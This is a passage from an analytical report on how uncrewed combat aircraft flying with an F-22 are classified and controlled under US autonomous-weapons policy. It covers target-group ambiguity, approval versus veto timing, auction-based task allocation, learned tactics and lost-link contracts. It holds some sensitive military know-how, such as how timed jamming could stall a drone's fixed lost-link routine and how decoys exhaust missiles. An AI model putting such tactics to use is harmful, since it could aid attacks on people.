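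Every weapon under the directive, autonomous or not, must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means people must have a role in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. A commander who studied the air traffic in the box before authorising attacks on any Su-35 might satisfy the requirement without knowing of any specific target.

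Public statements often describe a stricter rule than the directive contains. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the directive did not require this and that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 revision did not add that requirement.

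One exemption from the senior review covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed craft locally against sudden or mass attacks, as long as they select only materiel, meaning military equipment. A CCA that shot down missiles heading for the tanker would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a CCA that attacked fighters 60 kilometres away would. The Pentagon's dictionary defines materiel to include aircraft, even with people inside, but 60 kilometres may be too far to count as "local defense".

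A separate exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and it omits the word "local". Read literally, it could give a CCA more freedom to defend another CCA than to defend the tanker's crew, which the drafters may not have intended. Neither exemption would cover a CCA that searched for Su-35s to attack.

The review could also affect the Air Force's plan to swap mission autonomy packages between aircraft. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if it receives substantially different algorithms, targets or missions. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing a machine-learning system can take longer than developing its next version. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that officials can review a weapon throughout its development.

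It is not publicly known whether officials have reviewed any CCA under the directive. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). CCAs would not need the review if the Air Force intends them to attack only targets that an operator has selected.

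### When the target group changes

Much therefore depends on what counts as a specific target group. The directive defines it as a discrete group of potential targets, such as "a particular flight of enemy aircraft". The definition works well while the flight's four aircraft stay together and in view.

Suppose a fifth aircraft joins the other four after the pilot approves the attack. If the order lists four track numbers, the CCAs are not allowed to attack the newcomer, but if the order refers to "that formation", they might treat the newcomer as a member. The directive's example could support either reading. A fixed list seems closer to the definition, because the pilot has not selected the fifth aircraft or seen any evidence about it, and it could be a friendly fighter chasing the other four. But with a fixed list, a hostile newcomer could fire at the CCAs while they wait for the pilot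 to add it.

Even a fixed list can be ambiguous if tracks and aircraft don't correspond one to one. If track 7 was two fighters flying close together, and they separate after the approval, the sensors will show two objects where the pilot chose one. The tracking software might keep the number 7 for one fighter and give the other a new number. That numbering would then determine which fighter the CCAs may attack, though the pilot probably never thought about it.

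A target can also disappear and return. If track 8 flies behind a mountain and a CCA finds an aircraft nearby a minute later, the software has to decide whether it is track 8. By then, a fighter could be anywhere within 15 kilometres of where it disappeared. The match is probably right if the sky is otherwise empty and the aircraft uses the same radar, but if there is other traffic, the CCA might attack an aircraft that nobody chose.

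The directive's closest guidance concerns homing missiles that find their target only after launch. Such a missile is semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that its seeker will detect only the targets an operator selected. By analogy, a CCA could resume an attack on a lost target when little else could be in the area it searches. But the directive sets no minimum probability and no limit on how long the target may be out of sight. It does require that a weapon stop the attack or get further operator input if it cannot finish within the intended time and area.

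Just Security describes a similar problem on the ground. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. A tank moving at 30 kilometres per hour could travel 10 kilometres in those 20 minutes, so the drones might have to search more than 300 square kilometres and could find tanks from another unit. The order to attack a particular formation would then be close to an order to attack any tank in the area.

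A decoy could divert an attack under any of the four authorisations. Suppose track 9 releases a small drone that imitates its radar reflection. An order to attack track 9 does not cover the decoy, but the tracking software might label it track 9 by mistake. If the decoy appears as a new track, CCAs with a fixed list will not attack it. CCAs ordered to attack any aircraft of that type would fire at every convincing decoy, and if they had three missiles between them, two decoys would leave one missile for four real aircraft. Software with a mission aim would have to assess whether the decoy threatened the tanker, and might reasonably ignore it.

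The pilot could make the same mistake by approving a decoy, thinking it was a fighter. The directive lists decoys among the possible causes of a weapon's failure, along with jamming and coding errors. But a person would still have chosen the target, so the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous. The category therefore does not show how likely the weapon is to hit what the pilot meant to hit.

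### Proposals to change the definitions

Just Security urges the Pentagon to clarify how tightly operators must define a target group, but does not call for an entirely new set of definitions. For CCAs, a useful clarification would state whether membership is fixed when the pilot approves the group and how long the approval lasts after the CCAs lose sight of a member.

Bill S.4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June, would put definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons into law. It repeats the Pentagon's definition of a specific target group, which excludes general types of target. But it would count a weapon as autonomous if it can "identify, select, or engage" targets without a person, whereas the Pentagon's directive requires that it "select and engage" them. Read literally, the bill would classify a CCA as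 autonomous if it could identify aircraft by itself, even if it could not attack without approval. The bill also lets semi-autonomous weapons identify potential targets, so the same CCA would fit both definitions.

The directive also lets a semi-autonomous weapon choose when to fire, but the bill mentions only "providing input" on timing. A person might therefore have to order each shot even after approving the group of targets, though the bill's list of permitted functions is not exhaustive.

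The bill is clearer about the fifth aircraft. It would require a "designated commander", the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, to review any attack on a previously unauthorised target. This officer would often not be the pilot. The rule would guard against the group of targets gradually expanding during a fight, but the commander's answer might arrive after a new aircraft had fired. The bill would also broaden a rule on lost communications that appears in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) but not in the 2023 text.

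S.4697 seems unlikely to become law in this form. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill largely followed a separate proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's draft would put the existing senior review into law and require ways for operators to supervise and stop a weapon. In the summer, it was uncertain whether that draft would pass.

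CSIS instead objects that people apply the definition to the drone or missile and overlook the software that directs it. That software may combine data from many sensors, choose targets and assign them to aircraft. CSIS wants the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets, whether it is inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere. This would matter for CCAs if software on the ground or aboard the F-22 picked the targets and the CCAs only carried out the attack.

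The directive's existing wording may already cover that case. It uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which includes the equipment needed to use a weapon as well as the weapon itself, so an official could reasonably count the targeting software. CSIS also suggests that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That seems too broad, since it could include a program that only sorts reconnaissance photographs. But CSIS identifies a real risk, because a review of the aircraft alone could miss where the target is chosen.

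### Approval before action and action unless vetoed

Directive 3000.09 classes a CCA that waits for approval of each target as semi-autonomous, and one that attacks targets of its own choosing unless vetoed as autonomous, even if the pilot watches every attack. The ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 puts these two arrangements next to each other, at levels five and six.

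A veto can also apply to a target the pilot has already chosen. If the pilot approves tracks 7 to 10 and the CCAs then announce each shot, the veto concerns only whether and when to fire. The CCAs remain semi-autonomous, and the pilot gets a last chance to notice that something has changed.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared the two methods in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. They worked manually, with software that needed their approval before acting, and with software that acted unless they stopped it. The software's advice was always right for some participants and right 95 per cent of the time for others, and none of them knew in advance how reliable it would be.

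The researchers measured how efficiently people completed the mission and how well they caught bad advice, and asked them about workload, awareness and trust. Requiring the software to get approval before acting had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and letting the software act unless vetoed. The workload results were less simple, because ratings of workload, awareness and trust depended on the other conditions as well as the method. One plausible explanation for the performance advantages is that the software did most of the preparation, while having to answer kept people paying attention.

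The experiment is a reason to prefer approval when there is time, but the participants did not have to fly a fighter. There were also few participants, and only some of them saw any bad advice.

Cummings and Mitchell's experiment partly supports the opposite view, since waiting reduced people's capacity least in the version that fired unless someone vetoed it. This suggests that a veto saves time, though very few people tried that version.

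Approval can also fail to catch errors. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), airline pilots accepted or rejected changes that an automated system proposed. Time pressure made them worse at noticing when a proposal conflicted with their own goals. Approving a proposal without understanding it takes longer than ignoring a veto window, and may not prevent any more mistakes.

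A slow datalink makes a veto even less useful. If the CCA has to wait six seconds for a Link 16 time slot to announce an attack, and the pilot has to wait another six to send a veto, a ten-second window will close before the veto arrives, even if the pilot reacts instantly, and the veto won't stop the attack. If the CCA needed the pilot's approval instead, a late reply would only delay the attack.

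### Eight targets in 67 seconds

Suppose eight hostile aircraft approach the CCAs at a closing speed of 600 metres per second. The pilot receives all eight tracks when the aircraft are 80 kilometres from the CCAs and has to decide on the attack before they are 40 kilometres away. Judging and approving each target takes ten seconds.

- Time available: 40,000 metres ÷ 600 metres per second = about 67 seconds
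- Eight separate approvals: 8 × 10 = 80 seconds
- One group approval, if it takes 20 seconds: 20 seconds, with 47 to spare

If each target needs separate approval, the pilot has time for six, and the CCAs hold fire on the other two. The order in which the software presents the targets determines which two escape. A pilot who can spare only a fifth of their attention has about 13 seconds in total, enough for one target.

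If the CCAs attack unless the pilot vetoes, the result depends on how long they wait. Suppose they announce all eight attacks at once and give the pilot 30 seconds. The pilot can examine three targets in that time, and the CCAs attack the other five, which no one has examined. Waiting the full 67 seconds would cut the number of unexamined targets to two. If the pilot had to approve each attack separately, the same two targets would go unexamined, but the CCAs would not fire at them.

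The group approval fits easily, and it keeps the CCAs semi-autonomous if the eight aircraft form a discrete group. But the 20 seconds come to 2.5 seconds per aircraft, and the semi-autonomous label doesn't settle whether that is enough for real control.

The numbers are invented, and modest changes would reverse the result. If the two sides closed at 400 metres per second, the pilot would have 100 seconds and could approve all eight targets separately. Cutting each approval to eight seconds would also be just enough. A 15-second dropout would leave time for only five separate approvals, but plenty for one group approval. The pilot could also approve the six obvious fighters as a group and use the remaining time on the two doubtful tracks. That would focus the pilot's attention where a mistake is most likely, if the display made the doubtful tracks easy to find.

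### Who chose the target in live missile shots

When an uncrewed jet fires a live missile, only an account of the test can show how people and software divided the decisions.

Boeing's MQ-28 destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over Australia in December 2025. According to Boeing, a crewed F/A-18F fighter found and tracked the target and shared the data with the MQ-28 and an E-7A radar aircraft. An operator aboard the E-7A had taken charge of the MQ-28, which moved into position and fired after the E-7A authorised it. A person aboard the E-7A, rather than the fighter pilot, therefore approved the attack. It is unclear from Boeing's account whether the operator or the MQ-28's software chose the exact moment of launch.

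The MQ-28 was acting as a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions, because people had selected its target. The test required little selection, since its planners had supplied a target drone. It is therefore good evidence that three aircraft can share a track and an authorisation, but no evidence of how the software would choose a target from several aircraft.

In the United States, the YFQ-44A fired a live missile in July 2026, and the YFQ-42A did so later. There seems to be no public account of who selected the target in either test, or of whether a person ordered the launch, approved it or could only have stopped it. Missile test planners normally choose the target in advance, so a person probably chose it before take-off. The person in charge of the YFQ-44A in July was probably not in a fighter cockpit, because an F-22 pilot first directed one of these aircraft in October.

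## How the uncrewed aircraft divide the work

Suppose an F-22 pilot approves an attack on three hostile aircraft, targets 1, 2 and 3, and assigns it to three CCAs, A, B and C. The pilot's message specifies which targets the group may attack but leaves open how the CCAs divide the work. Task allocation is the procedure for deciding which CCA goes where, which one switches on its radar, which one attacks which target, and which one takes over when another runs out of missiles or is shot down.

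The CCAs' jobs depend on one another. A CCA that transmits gives away its position, so it may be a poor choice for the attack that requires flying closest to the enemy. A missile may also need updates from an aircraft that keeps its radar on the target, which ties one CCA to another's attack until the missile arrives. If one CCA's radar then fails, the others may need new jobs as well.

### The lead, a deputy or the whole group

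The F-22's computer can assign each CCA its part, one CCA can act as deputy and assign the others theirs, or the CCAs can divide the work among themselves by exchanging messages.

| Who decides | What crosses the link | What the link has to provide | If the deciding aircraft disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead's computer | Reports from every CCA to the F-22, and assignments back | Two-way contact between the F-22 and every CCA | No new assignments |
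| A deputy | One task from the F-22, then reports and assignments among the CCAs | One message over the long link, then two-way contact with the deputy | The next CCA on an agreed list takes over |
| All the wingmen | One task from the F-22, then several rounds of messages among the CCAs | One message over the long link, then a path between any two CCAs, if necessary through a third | The others share out its tasks |

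If the F-22's computer divides the work, the pilot can see the proposed pairing and change it before any CCA acts on it. The Munich researchers moved planning to the crewed aircraft after negotiation between the drones had weakened their pilots' awareness. But a central computer still needs data from every aircraft, as *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) points out, and it creates a bottleneck and a single point of failure. The F-22 also has to transmit every time the plan changes, which may reveal its position.

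A deputy moves most of this traffic to the shorter links between wingmen, which are harder to jam. Replacing a lost deputy is difficult, however. If A is the deputy and B stops hearing from it, B cannot tell whether A has crashed or is only out of contact. If B takes over too soon, C may receive orders from two deputies. An agreed list sets the order in which CCAs take over, but they also need a rule for how long to wait.

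When all the wingmen take part in dividing the work, losing one of them removes only its own share. But this takes more rounds of messages, and the pilot may have trouble finding out why C went north, because no single aircraft may have made that decision. A team could also let the F-22 assign the work while the link works and switch to a deputy or a negotiation when it fails, as long as the switch does not expand what the CCAs may attack.

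### An auction without an auctioneer

The best-known method for letting vehicles settle the work among themselves comes from Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. Their consensus-based bundle algorithm resembles an auction in which the bidders keep the records. A bundle is the ordered list of tasks that one vehicle plans to do. The procedure has five steps:

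1. Score: each aircraft works out how well it could do each task, given the tasks already in its bundle.
2. Bid: it adds the task with the highest score to its bundle, as long as its score beats the highest bid it knows of, and continues until the bundle is full.
3. Exchange: it sends its neighbours a list of the highest bid it knows of for each task and who made it.
4. Yield: if a neighbour has a higher bid for a task, the aircraft gives that task up. It also drops every task it added later, because it calculated those scores on the assumption that it would do the lost task too.
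5. Repeat: the aircraft bid again on whatever is open, until nobody's list changes.

In the example, each CCA can take one target, and their scores are:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5 |

In the first round, A bids 9 for target 1, B bids 8 for the same target, and C bids 6 for target 2. After the aircraft exchange bids, B yields target 1 to A. B's score of 3 for target 2 cannot beat C's 6, so in the second round B bids 4 for target 3, and no other aircraft beats that bid. A therefore takes target 1, C takes target 2, and B takes target 3, for a total score of 9 + 6 + 4 = 19.

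Taking the highest score in the table first, then the highest that remains, gives the same answer. A better assignment would give target 2 to A, target 1 to B and target 3 to C, for a total of 8 + 8 + 5 = 21. A would lose one point, B would gain four and C would lose one, for a net gain of two. The auction misses this assignment because A keeps a target on which it has the highest bid.

Choi and colleagues proved that the auction's total score is always at least half of the best possible score. When each aircraft takes one target, each pairing that the auction settles can block at most two pairings in the best assignment, one with the same aircraft and one with the same target. Neither can score higher than the pairing that blocked it, because the auction would have settled the higher-scoring pairing first. The best total is therefore at most twice the auction's total.

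The auction always achieves at least half of the best possible total score, and in the earlier example it reached 90 per cent. But a result that meets this guarantee can still leave a target unattacked. Suppose A scores 10 for target 1 and 9 for target 2, while B scores 9 for target 1 and 0 for target 2 because its missiles cannot reach that far. The auction gives target 1 to A and nothing to B, for a total of 10, so nobody attacks target 2. Assigning target 2 to A and target 1 to B would give 18.

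The guarantee also assumes that an aircraft's score for a task never rises because it has taken on another task, and that the value of one aircraft's work doesn't depend on what the others do. The scores must be accurate, because a plan that reaches half of the best total score can still be poor if the scores are wrong. Enough messages must also get through for the bidding to finish before the situation changes.

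Two rounds can take a long time on a slow link, mostly because each CCA has to wait for a time slot. If each can transmit only every 12 seconds, two rounds take up to 24 seconds, and two sides closing at 600 metres per second come 14 kilometres nearer in that time. The CCAs may need more rounds if there are more targets or if messages have to pass through a third aircraft. Message size matters much less. If a list takes 32 bits per target, a list of eight targets takes 256 bits and fits easily into one Link 16 message.

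In a small team, each CCA could instead broadcast its three scores, then check all six possible assignments and arrive at the total of 21 after a single exchange. This works only if every aircraft receives the same nine numbers and breaks ties the same way. An auction makes more sense when the team is large or some aircraft cannot hear others. Its advantage is less obvious for the two to eight CCAs planners envision for each fighter.

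### Two missiles for one target, and one radar for two aircraft

A basic auction assigns each target to one aircraft. In air combat, two CCAs may need to fire at the same target, and the second missile is worth less than the first because the first may already have destroyed the target.

Mammadov and colleagues, two of whom work for Australia's defence research organisation, built their algorithm around this problem. Each aircraft bids the marginal return of its missile, meaning the expected damage it would add to what other aircraft have already promised, minus the cost of using it. Suppose a target is worth 10 points and each missile has a 60 per cent chance of destroying it:

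- First missile: 10 × 0.6 = 6
- Second missile: 10 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.4
- Third missile: 10 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.96

If each missile fired subtracts 2 points, only the first two are worth firing. An auction that credited every missile with the full 6 points would keep assigning missiles to a valuable target and leave other targets unattacked.

In this algorithm, each aircraft needs to know only its own weapons and a shared list of targets and their values. The team can accept several non-conflicting bids at once, which reduces the number of messages and so the chance that an enemy will locate a transmitter. In simulations, the algorithm made better assignments with less communication than two earlier methods. One of those methods was the single-task auction of Choi and colleagues, which cannot put two weapons on one target, so part of the improvement is unsurprising.

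Cooperation can also make a task worth more. B's attack may be worthless unless A keeps its radar on the target, and A's radar work may be pointless unless another aircraft attacks. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions* (Whitten, Choi and colleagues) extended the bundle algorithm to tasks whose value depends on whether an aircraft has taken on another task, or on when that other task happens. An aircraft can bid optimistically, assuming a partner will take the other task, or pessimistically, only once a partner has taken it. If B bids optimistically, it might fly towards the enemy and then have to turn back, but if both aircraft bid pessimistically, each might wait for the other.

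### When it matters who attacks which target

If the pilot removes target 3 from the approved target group, perhaps because it might be a neutral aircraft, the CCAs may attack only targets 1 and 2. They still decide which aircraft attacks each target, and there are six ways to pair two of the three CCAs with the two targets. The auction assigns A to target 1 and C to target 2, for a total of 15, and leaves B without a target. The best assignment is A to target 2 and B to target 1, for a total of 16, which leaves C without a target.

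If A, B and C carry the same missile and share the same tracks, which of them attacks which target matters little except for fuel use. The same two hostile aircraft come under attack either way, so a busy pilot has little reason to check the pairing.

The choice of aircraft matters more if the CCAs differ. Suppose an airliner is flying a few kilometres from target 2. A has an infrared sensor that can tell the two aircraft apart, while C relies on a radar track received from B. If the scores reflect only the chance of hitting the target, C wins target 2 with its score of 6 because A is busy with target 1. But C's missile might be more likely than A's to lock on to the airliner. A pilot who approved the attack expecting A's sensor to be used would then have authorised a riskier attack than intended.

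The pilot could prevent this by adding "A takes target 2". B would then take target 1, and the team's score would rise to 16. Usually, though, a restriction lowers the score. Designers could instead subtract points for danger to civilians, but then a large enough gain in speed or fuel would outweigh the danger. It would be safer to bar any CCA from attacking near an airliner unless it has a sensor that can tell the airliner from the target. The software could apply this rule before the bidding starts.

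Pairing also has tactical consequences, because the CCA that attacks target 1 may have to leave the F-22's side or use the team's last long-range missile. Someone has to assign values to these consequences before the flight. In Mammadov and colleagues' version, the result depends on the value of each target and the cost of each weapon, so whoever sets those numbers influences every later pairing without knowing the details of any particular fight.

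### Bidding over a poor link

Choi and colleagues showed that their method tolerates differences in the information each aircraft has and changes in which aircraft can receive each other's messages. But the aircraft can still reach conflicting assignments, for instance if messages are lost or if A's target 2 and B's target 3 are the same fighter. The original algorithm also has the aircraft exchange their lists at the same time, which is hard to arrange in flight. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues developed a version for aircraft that send and receive at different times in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*.

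*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared six allocation methods on a simple job in which four simulated robots had to visit ten known places on a grid. In one test, the robots stood still and tried to agree on a plan. A plan counted as stable if it covered every place exactly once and then stopped changing. With perfect delivery, the asynchronous bundle algorithm produced a stable plan in 98 of 100 trials. When half the messages were lost, it found a complete plan in 35 trials and kept it in 9 of them.

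Two other methods succeeded in all 100 trials even then. In the first, each robot works out the same assignment from shared data, as three CCAs could do with a table of nine scores. But the robots in this test all started with the same complete data, so they did not need to exchange messages. CCAs would first have to send one another data on their fuel, weapons and tracks over the same poor link. In the second method, each robot predicts what its neighbours will do and checks its predictions against their messages. Its success is stronger evidence because it depended on the faulty link to some extent.

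The difference was much smaller once the robots started moving. Averaged over all the degraded links, the busiest robot travelled about 10 per cent farther under the bundle algorithm than under the best method. The robots kept revising their plans, so a disagreement usually led to a detour. They also visited places that a teammate had already dealt with. When the goal was to keep total travel low, this happened between one and about three times per mission, depending on the method. This does a robot little harm, but a CCA that makes the same mistake may waste one of its few missiles.

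Waiting for full agreement before moving can also be a mistake. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, simulated drones on missions such as search and rescue whose radios reached only 250 metres, so the swarm kept splitting into groups that could not contact each other. Drones that negotiated while flying completed about 80 per cent of their tasks, about 20 percentage points more than with methods that settled everything before moving and about seven points more than with the bundle algorithm's rules run in flight. CCAs could likewise begin their approach before they had agreed on everything, but they would have to settle the rest before any aircraft fired.

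Each new target or lost aircraft can restart the bidding. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) calls this a core weakness of the bundle algorithm because the messages can overload a limited link just when tasks are changing. In the example, if C ran out of missiles, it could announce this and the others would bid for its target. If C went silent, A and B would have to decide how long to treat its last bid as valid. They could waste a missile by releasing the target too early, or give the target time to shoot by waiting too long.

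### Team tactics that software learns

Auctions require people to list the tasks and write the scoring rules. Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy, which turns what an aircraft observes into its next action. Software flies a very large number of simulated fights, the programmers reward good results, and training gradually favours the behaviour that led to them. The programmers don't have to specify that one aircraft should attack while another distracts the enemy.

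*DRG-MAPPO* (2026) illustrates a simulated two-against-two fight in which one aircraft, the "supporter", kept flying forward and drew the enemy's fire while the "leader" flew around the side to attack. In another phase, both aircraft fired at the same opponent from different angles. As the threat shrank, the supporter switched to attacking and hit a target. An auction could produce the first manoeuvre only if someone had listed "draw fire" as a task. Because this is a single fight against opponents that followed fixed rules, it shows that such teamwork can emerge, but not how reliably.

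The example also shows why a pilot might dislike learned tactics. Even if the pilot approved both targets, the order of attack and the use of one CCA as bait would come from the policy's training. It is also much harder for an engineer to work out why a policy sent one aircraft forward than to reconstruct an auction from its bids.

Training can prepare a team for missing messages. In *UC-PSRO*, Jiang (2026) trained 25 simulated drones to reach a defended objective while cutting more and more of the links between them. In later tests, these teams succeeded 35 per cent of the time with no links cut at random and 62 per cent with three-quarters of them cut. This difference does not establish that jamming helps, because results varied widely among the five training runs, and the drones had finished training with many links cut, so full communication may have been less familiar to them.

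Jiang's most useful result is the comparison with a simple rule-based controller, which steered each drone towards the objective and away from threats and teammates. The controller succeeded every time, at every level of lost communication. The task suited it, because enough drones only had to survive and reach one place, without dividing up targets. Even so, anyone who proposes a learned tactic for CCAs should first have to show that it outperforms a controller this simple.

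Jiang also tried to train policies that a commander could adjust without retraining, by changing the weights on mission progress, survival, enemy losses, time and risk. This would be close to descriptive control, since a pilot could ask for more caution. With the training available on a single consumer graphics card, these adjustable policies almost never completed the mission. More computing power might fix this, but a policy that follows many different intentions is harder to train than one that follows a single intention.

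Teams trained by reinforcement learning may cope better with losing a member than teams that bid for tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, Lamenza, de Souza and Endler (2026) trained drones in teams of different sizes to collect data from wireless sensors. The teams remained effective after permanently losing drones, and including such losses in training brought no consistent benefit. A policy trained in teams of several sizes may therefore need no new round of bidding when an aircraft is lost. However, the study used stationary sensors that did not attack the drones.

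The two approaches can also work together. An auction could assign targets to aircraft, and a learned policy could fly each attack. Separate software could block any launch at a target outside the approved group, whatever the policy had learned. The assignments would remain easy to inspect, although a policy might still use a teammate as bait on the way to the target.

### Combat beyond visual range in flight

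Learning to fight at long range is harder than learning to dogfight. *BVR Sim* (2026), which describes an open simulator for beyond-visual-range combat, says this is partly because decisions take effect late and often cannot be reversed, and results arrive only at the end. If a missile takes a minute to reach its target, it is hard to tell which of the many choices made in that minute led to the hit, and which aircraft made them. The aircraft also have to coordinate despite imperfect information about the enemy. The simulator handles flight control separately, as a CCA does, so training can focus on tactics.

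The Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, aims to have several aircraft carry out tactics together beyond visual range. It is developing models that account for uncertainty about both sides, including deception, and software that can make tactical decisions across the team in real time. Testing begins on crewed F-16s and is then due to move to an uncrewed combat aircraft.

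DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 in flight, with a pilot in the cockpit who could switch between human and AI control. The test involved only one aircraft, so it did not show how several would divide the work. According to Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat*, the programme plans to move to flights with several aircraft over the next 12 to 24 months. In September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights by AI as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. CCAs running Hivemind practised long-range tactics together in October, but public accounts do not explain how they divided the work.

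An earlier test by Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, shows more clearly how a person and software divided the decisions. According to The War Zone, in flights in 2024 a "battle manager" aboard an L-39, a small jet trainer, used a touchscreen to assign targets to two L-29s, older trainers that stood in for drones. AI software sent commands directly to the L-29s' autopilots. The two jets then worked together to defeat two mock enemy jets, using simulated sensors and weapons. It was the third test in the series and the first in which a person supervised the AI in real time from another aircraft.

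In these flights, one person in the air directed two AI-controlled jets, whereas the F-22 pilots in later tests directed one drone at a time. The battle manager only had to manage the other jets, a narrower job than a fighter pilot's. Lockheed Martin's description does not make clear whether this person gave each L-29 its own target or gave both targets to the pair. With two jets and two targets, there were only two ways to assign one target to each jet. If the battle manager chose between them, the software coordinated only how the jets flew the attack, and the test showed little about whether they could have divided the targets themselves.

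## What the aircraft do when contact with the pilot is lost

When jamming or distance cuts a CCA off from the F-22, the pilot can no longer approve a target, change a task or stop an attack. The CCA has to rely on the orders it already has.

When older drones lose contact with the pilot, they follow a lost-link routine, a fixed set of actions that the crew loads before take-off. An MQ-9 Reaper might circle for a while in case the signal returns, climb to improve its line of sight, and then follow a stored route home. Search, who evaluated Reaper pilots before flying CCAs, points out that people know in advance what such an aircraft will do on its own. Air traffic controllers can then keep other aircraft out of its way.

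The lost-link routine can fail even in uncontested airspace. In September 2009 a Reaper over Afghanistan stopped responding to its crew and kept flying towards the border, so a US Air Force fighter fired a missile at it to stop it leaving the country.

In a fight, each step of the routine causes trouble. A circling CCA is easy to hit, and one shielded by a ridge becomes visible to enemy radar when it climbs. If a jammer cuts off three CCAs at once, all three may climb to the same height and turn toward the same point. Their route home may also lead past the F-22, whose pilot would see fast aircraft coming from the enemy's direction with no datalink to identify them.

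The enemy can also exploit a fixed routine. Suppose a CCA turns for home whenever it loses the link and resumes its course when the link returns. At 250 metres per second, a one-minute dropout takes it back 15 kilometres, and it needs another minute to regain that ground. An enemy could stop it from getting any closer by jamming the link for one minute in every two.

### Communications-out contracts

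Human pilots agree before take-off what each will do if the radios fail, and they call this a contract. One common contract covers a wingman who loses sight of the lead in cloud. In level flight, the wingman turns away for a set number of seconds and then resumes the original heading, while the lead flies straight on. Neither has to transmit, because each knows what the other is doing. Other contracts settle where the flight will meet again or when to give up an attack.

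Penney urged the Air Force to develop "Comm-Out" contingency plans for CCAs too, along with more resilient connections. One such plan might be: "If you hear nothing from me for 60 seconds, stay at your assigned height and finish the attacks I have approved, but start no new ones after 14:26. Then go to the meeting point and wait ten minutes. If the link is still down, fly home by the southern route."

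A contract differs from a lost-link routine mainly because it depends on the mission. The pilot could choose one contract for escorting a tanker and another for attacking a radar site, and change it in flight with a message of a few bits. But if that message gets lost, the CCA will follow the old contract while the pilot expects it to follow the new one. The pilot should therefore treat the old contract as still in force until the CCA acknowledges the new one.

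The contract needs a separate provision for planned silence, because an F-22 pilot who stops transmitting to stay hidden doesn't want the CCAs to abandon their task and return to base. The pilot could transmit briefly every five minutes, and the CCAs would start counting time without contact only when an expected message failed to arrive. However, they would then take longer to notice a real loss of contact.

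Search's account suggests that newer mission software may not follow scripts at all. A contract for such software would have to set limits and leave the route open. An open route gives the CCA more room to respond to threats, but the pilot no longer knows where to look for it. After five minutes of silence, a CCA flying at 250 metres per second could be anywhere within 75 kilometres of its last reported position. A fixed meeting point and a fixed route home would at least make the end of the flight predictable.

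### Authorities that can survive a break

A contract can give a CCA only part of its authority. The table illustrates a fairly cautious contract for each link state and is not US policy.

| Authority | Everyone connected | Lead cut off | Every aircraft isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep safe separation | CCAs share positions, and the pilot can move them | CCAs share positions | Each keeps to its own height band and watches with its own sensors |
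| Sense or jam | As the pilot orders | As last ordered, with the CCAs taking turns to transmit | As last ordered, until a set time |
| Divide non-lethal tasks afresh | Yes | Yes, among the CCAs | No, each keeps its last role |
| Defend itself | Evade and jam, and fire with the pilot's permission | Evade and jam, and fire only at incoming missiles | The same |
| Complete an attack on a chosen target | Yes, and the pilot can stop it | Yes, until the approval expires | Only if its own sensors have followed the target without a break |
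| Choose a new target | The pilot chooses | No | No |

The aircraft must stay apart whenever contact is lost. If each keeps to its own height band, with one at 9,000 metres, another at 10,000 and a third at 11,000, they can cross paths safely without exchanging messages. This fails when one of them dives out of its band to escape a missile, and the others then have only their own sensors to detect the diving aircraft.

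Jamming is the easiest use of force to justify under US policy. The Department of Defense exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, and it does not require an operator to supervise them. The 2012 version of its directive on autonomous weapons gave some forms of electronic attack as an example. But a CCA that keeps jamming after it loses contact may also block friendly radios, including the link it is trying to recover, and nobody can tell it to stop. A time limit on jamming would help.

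The aircraft need to exchange messages to reassign non-lethal tasks. If aircraft C was the only one watching the north and its radar fails, A and B can cover the gap as long as they can hear C or notice its absence. If none of the aircraft can communicate with each other, they may all move north or all stay where they are. Keeping their last agreed roles wastes some effort but makes their behavior predictable.

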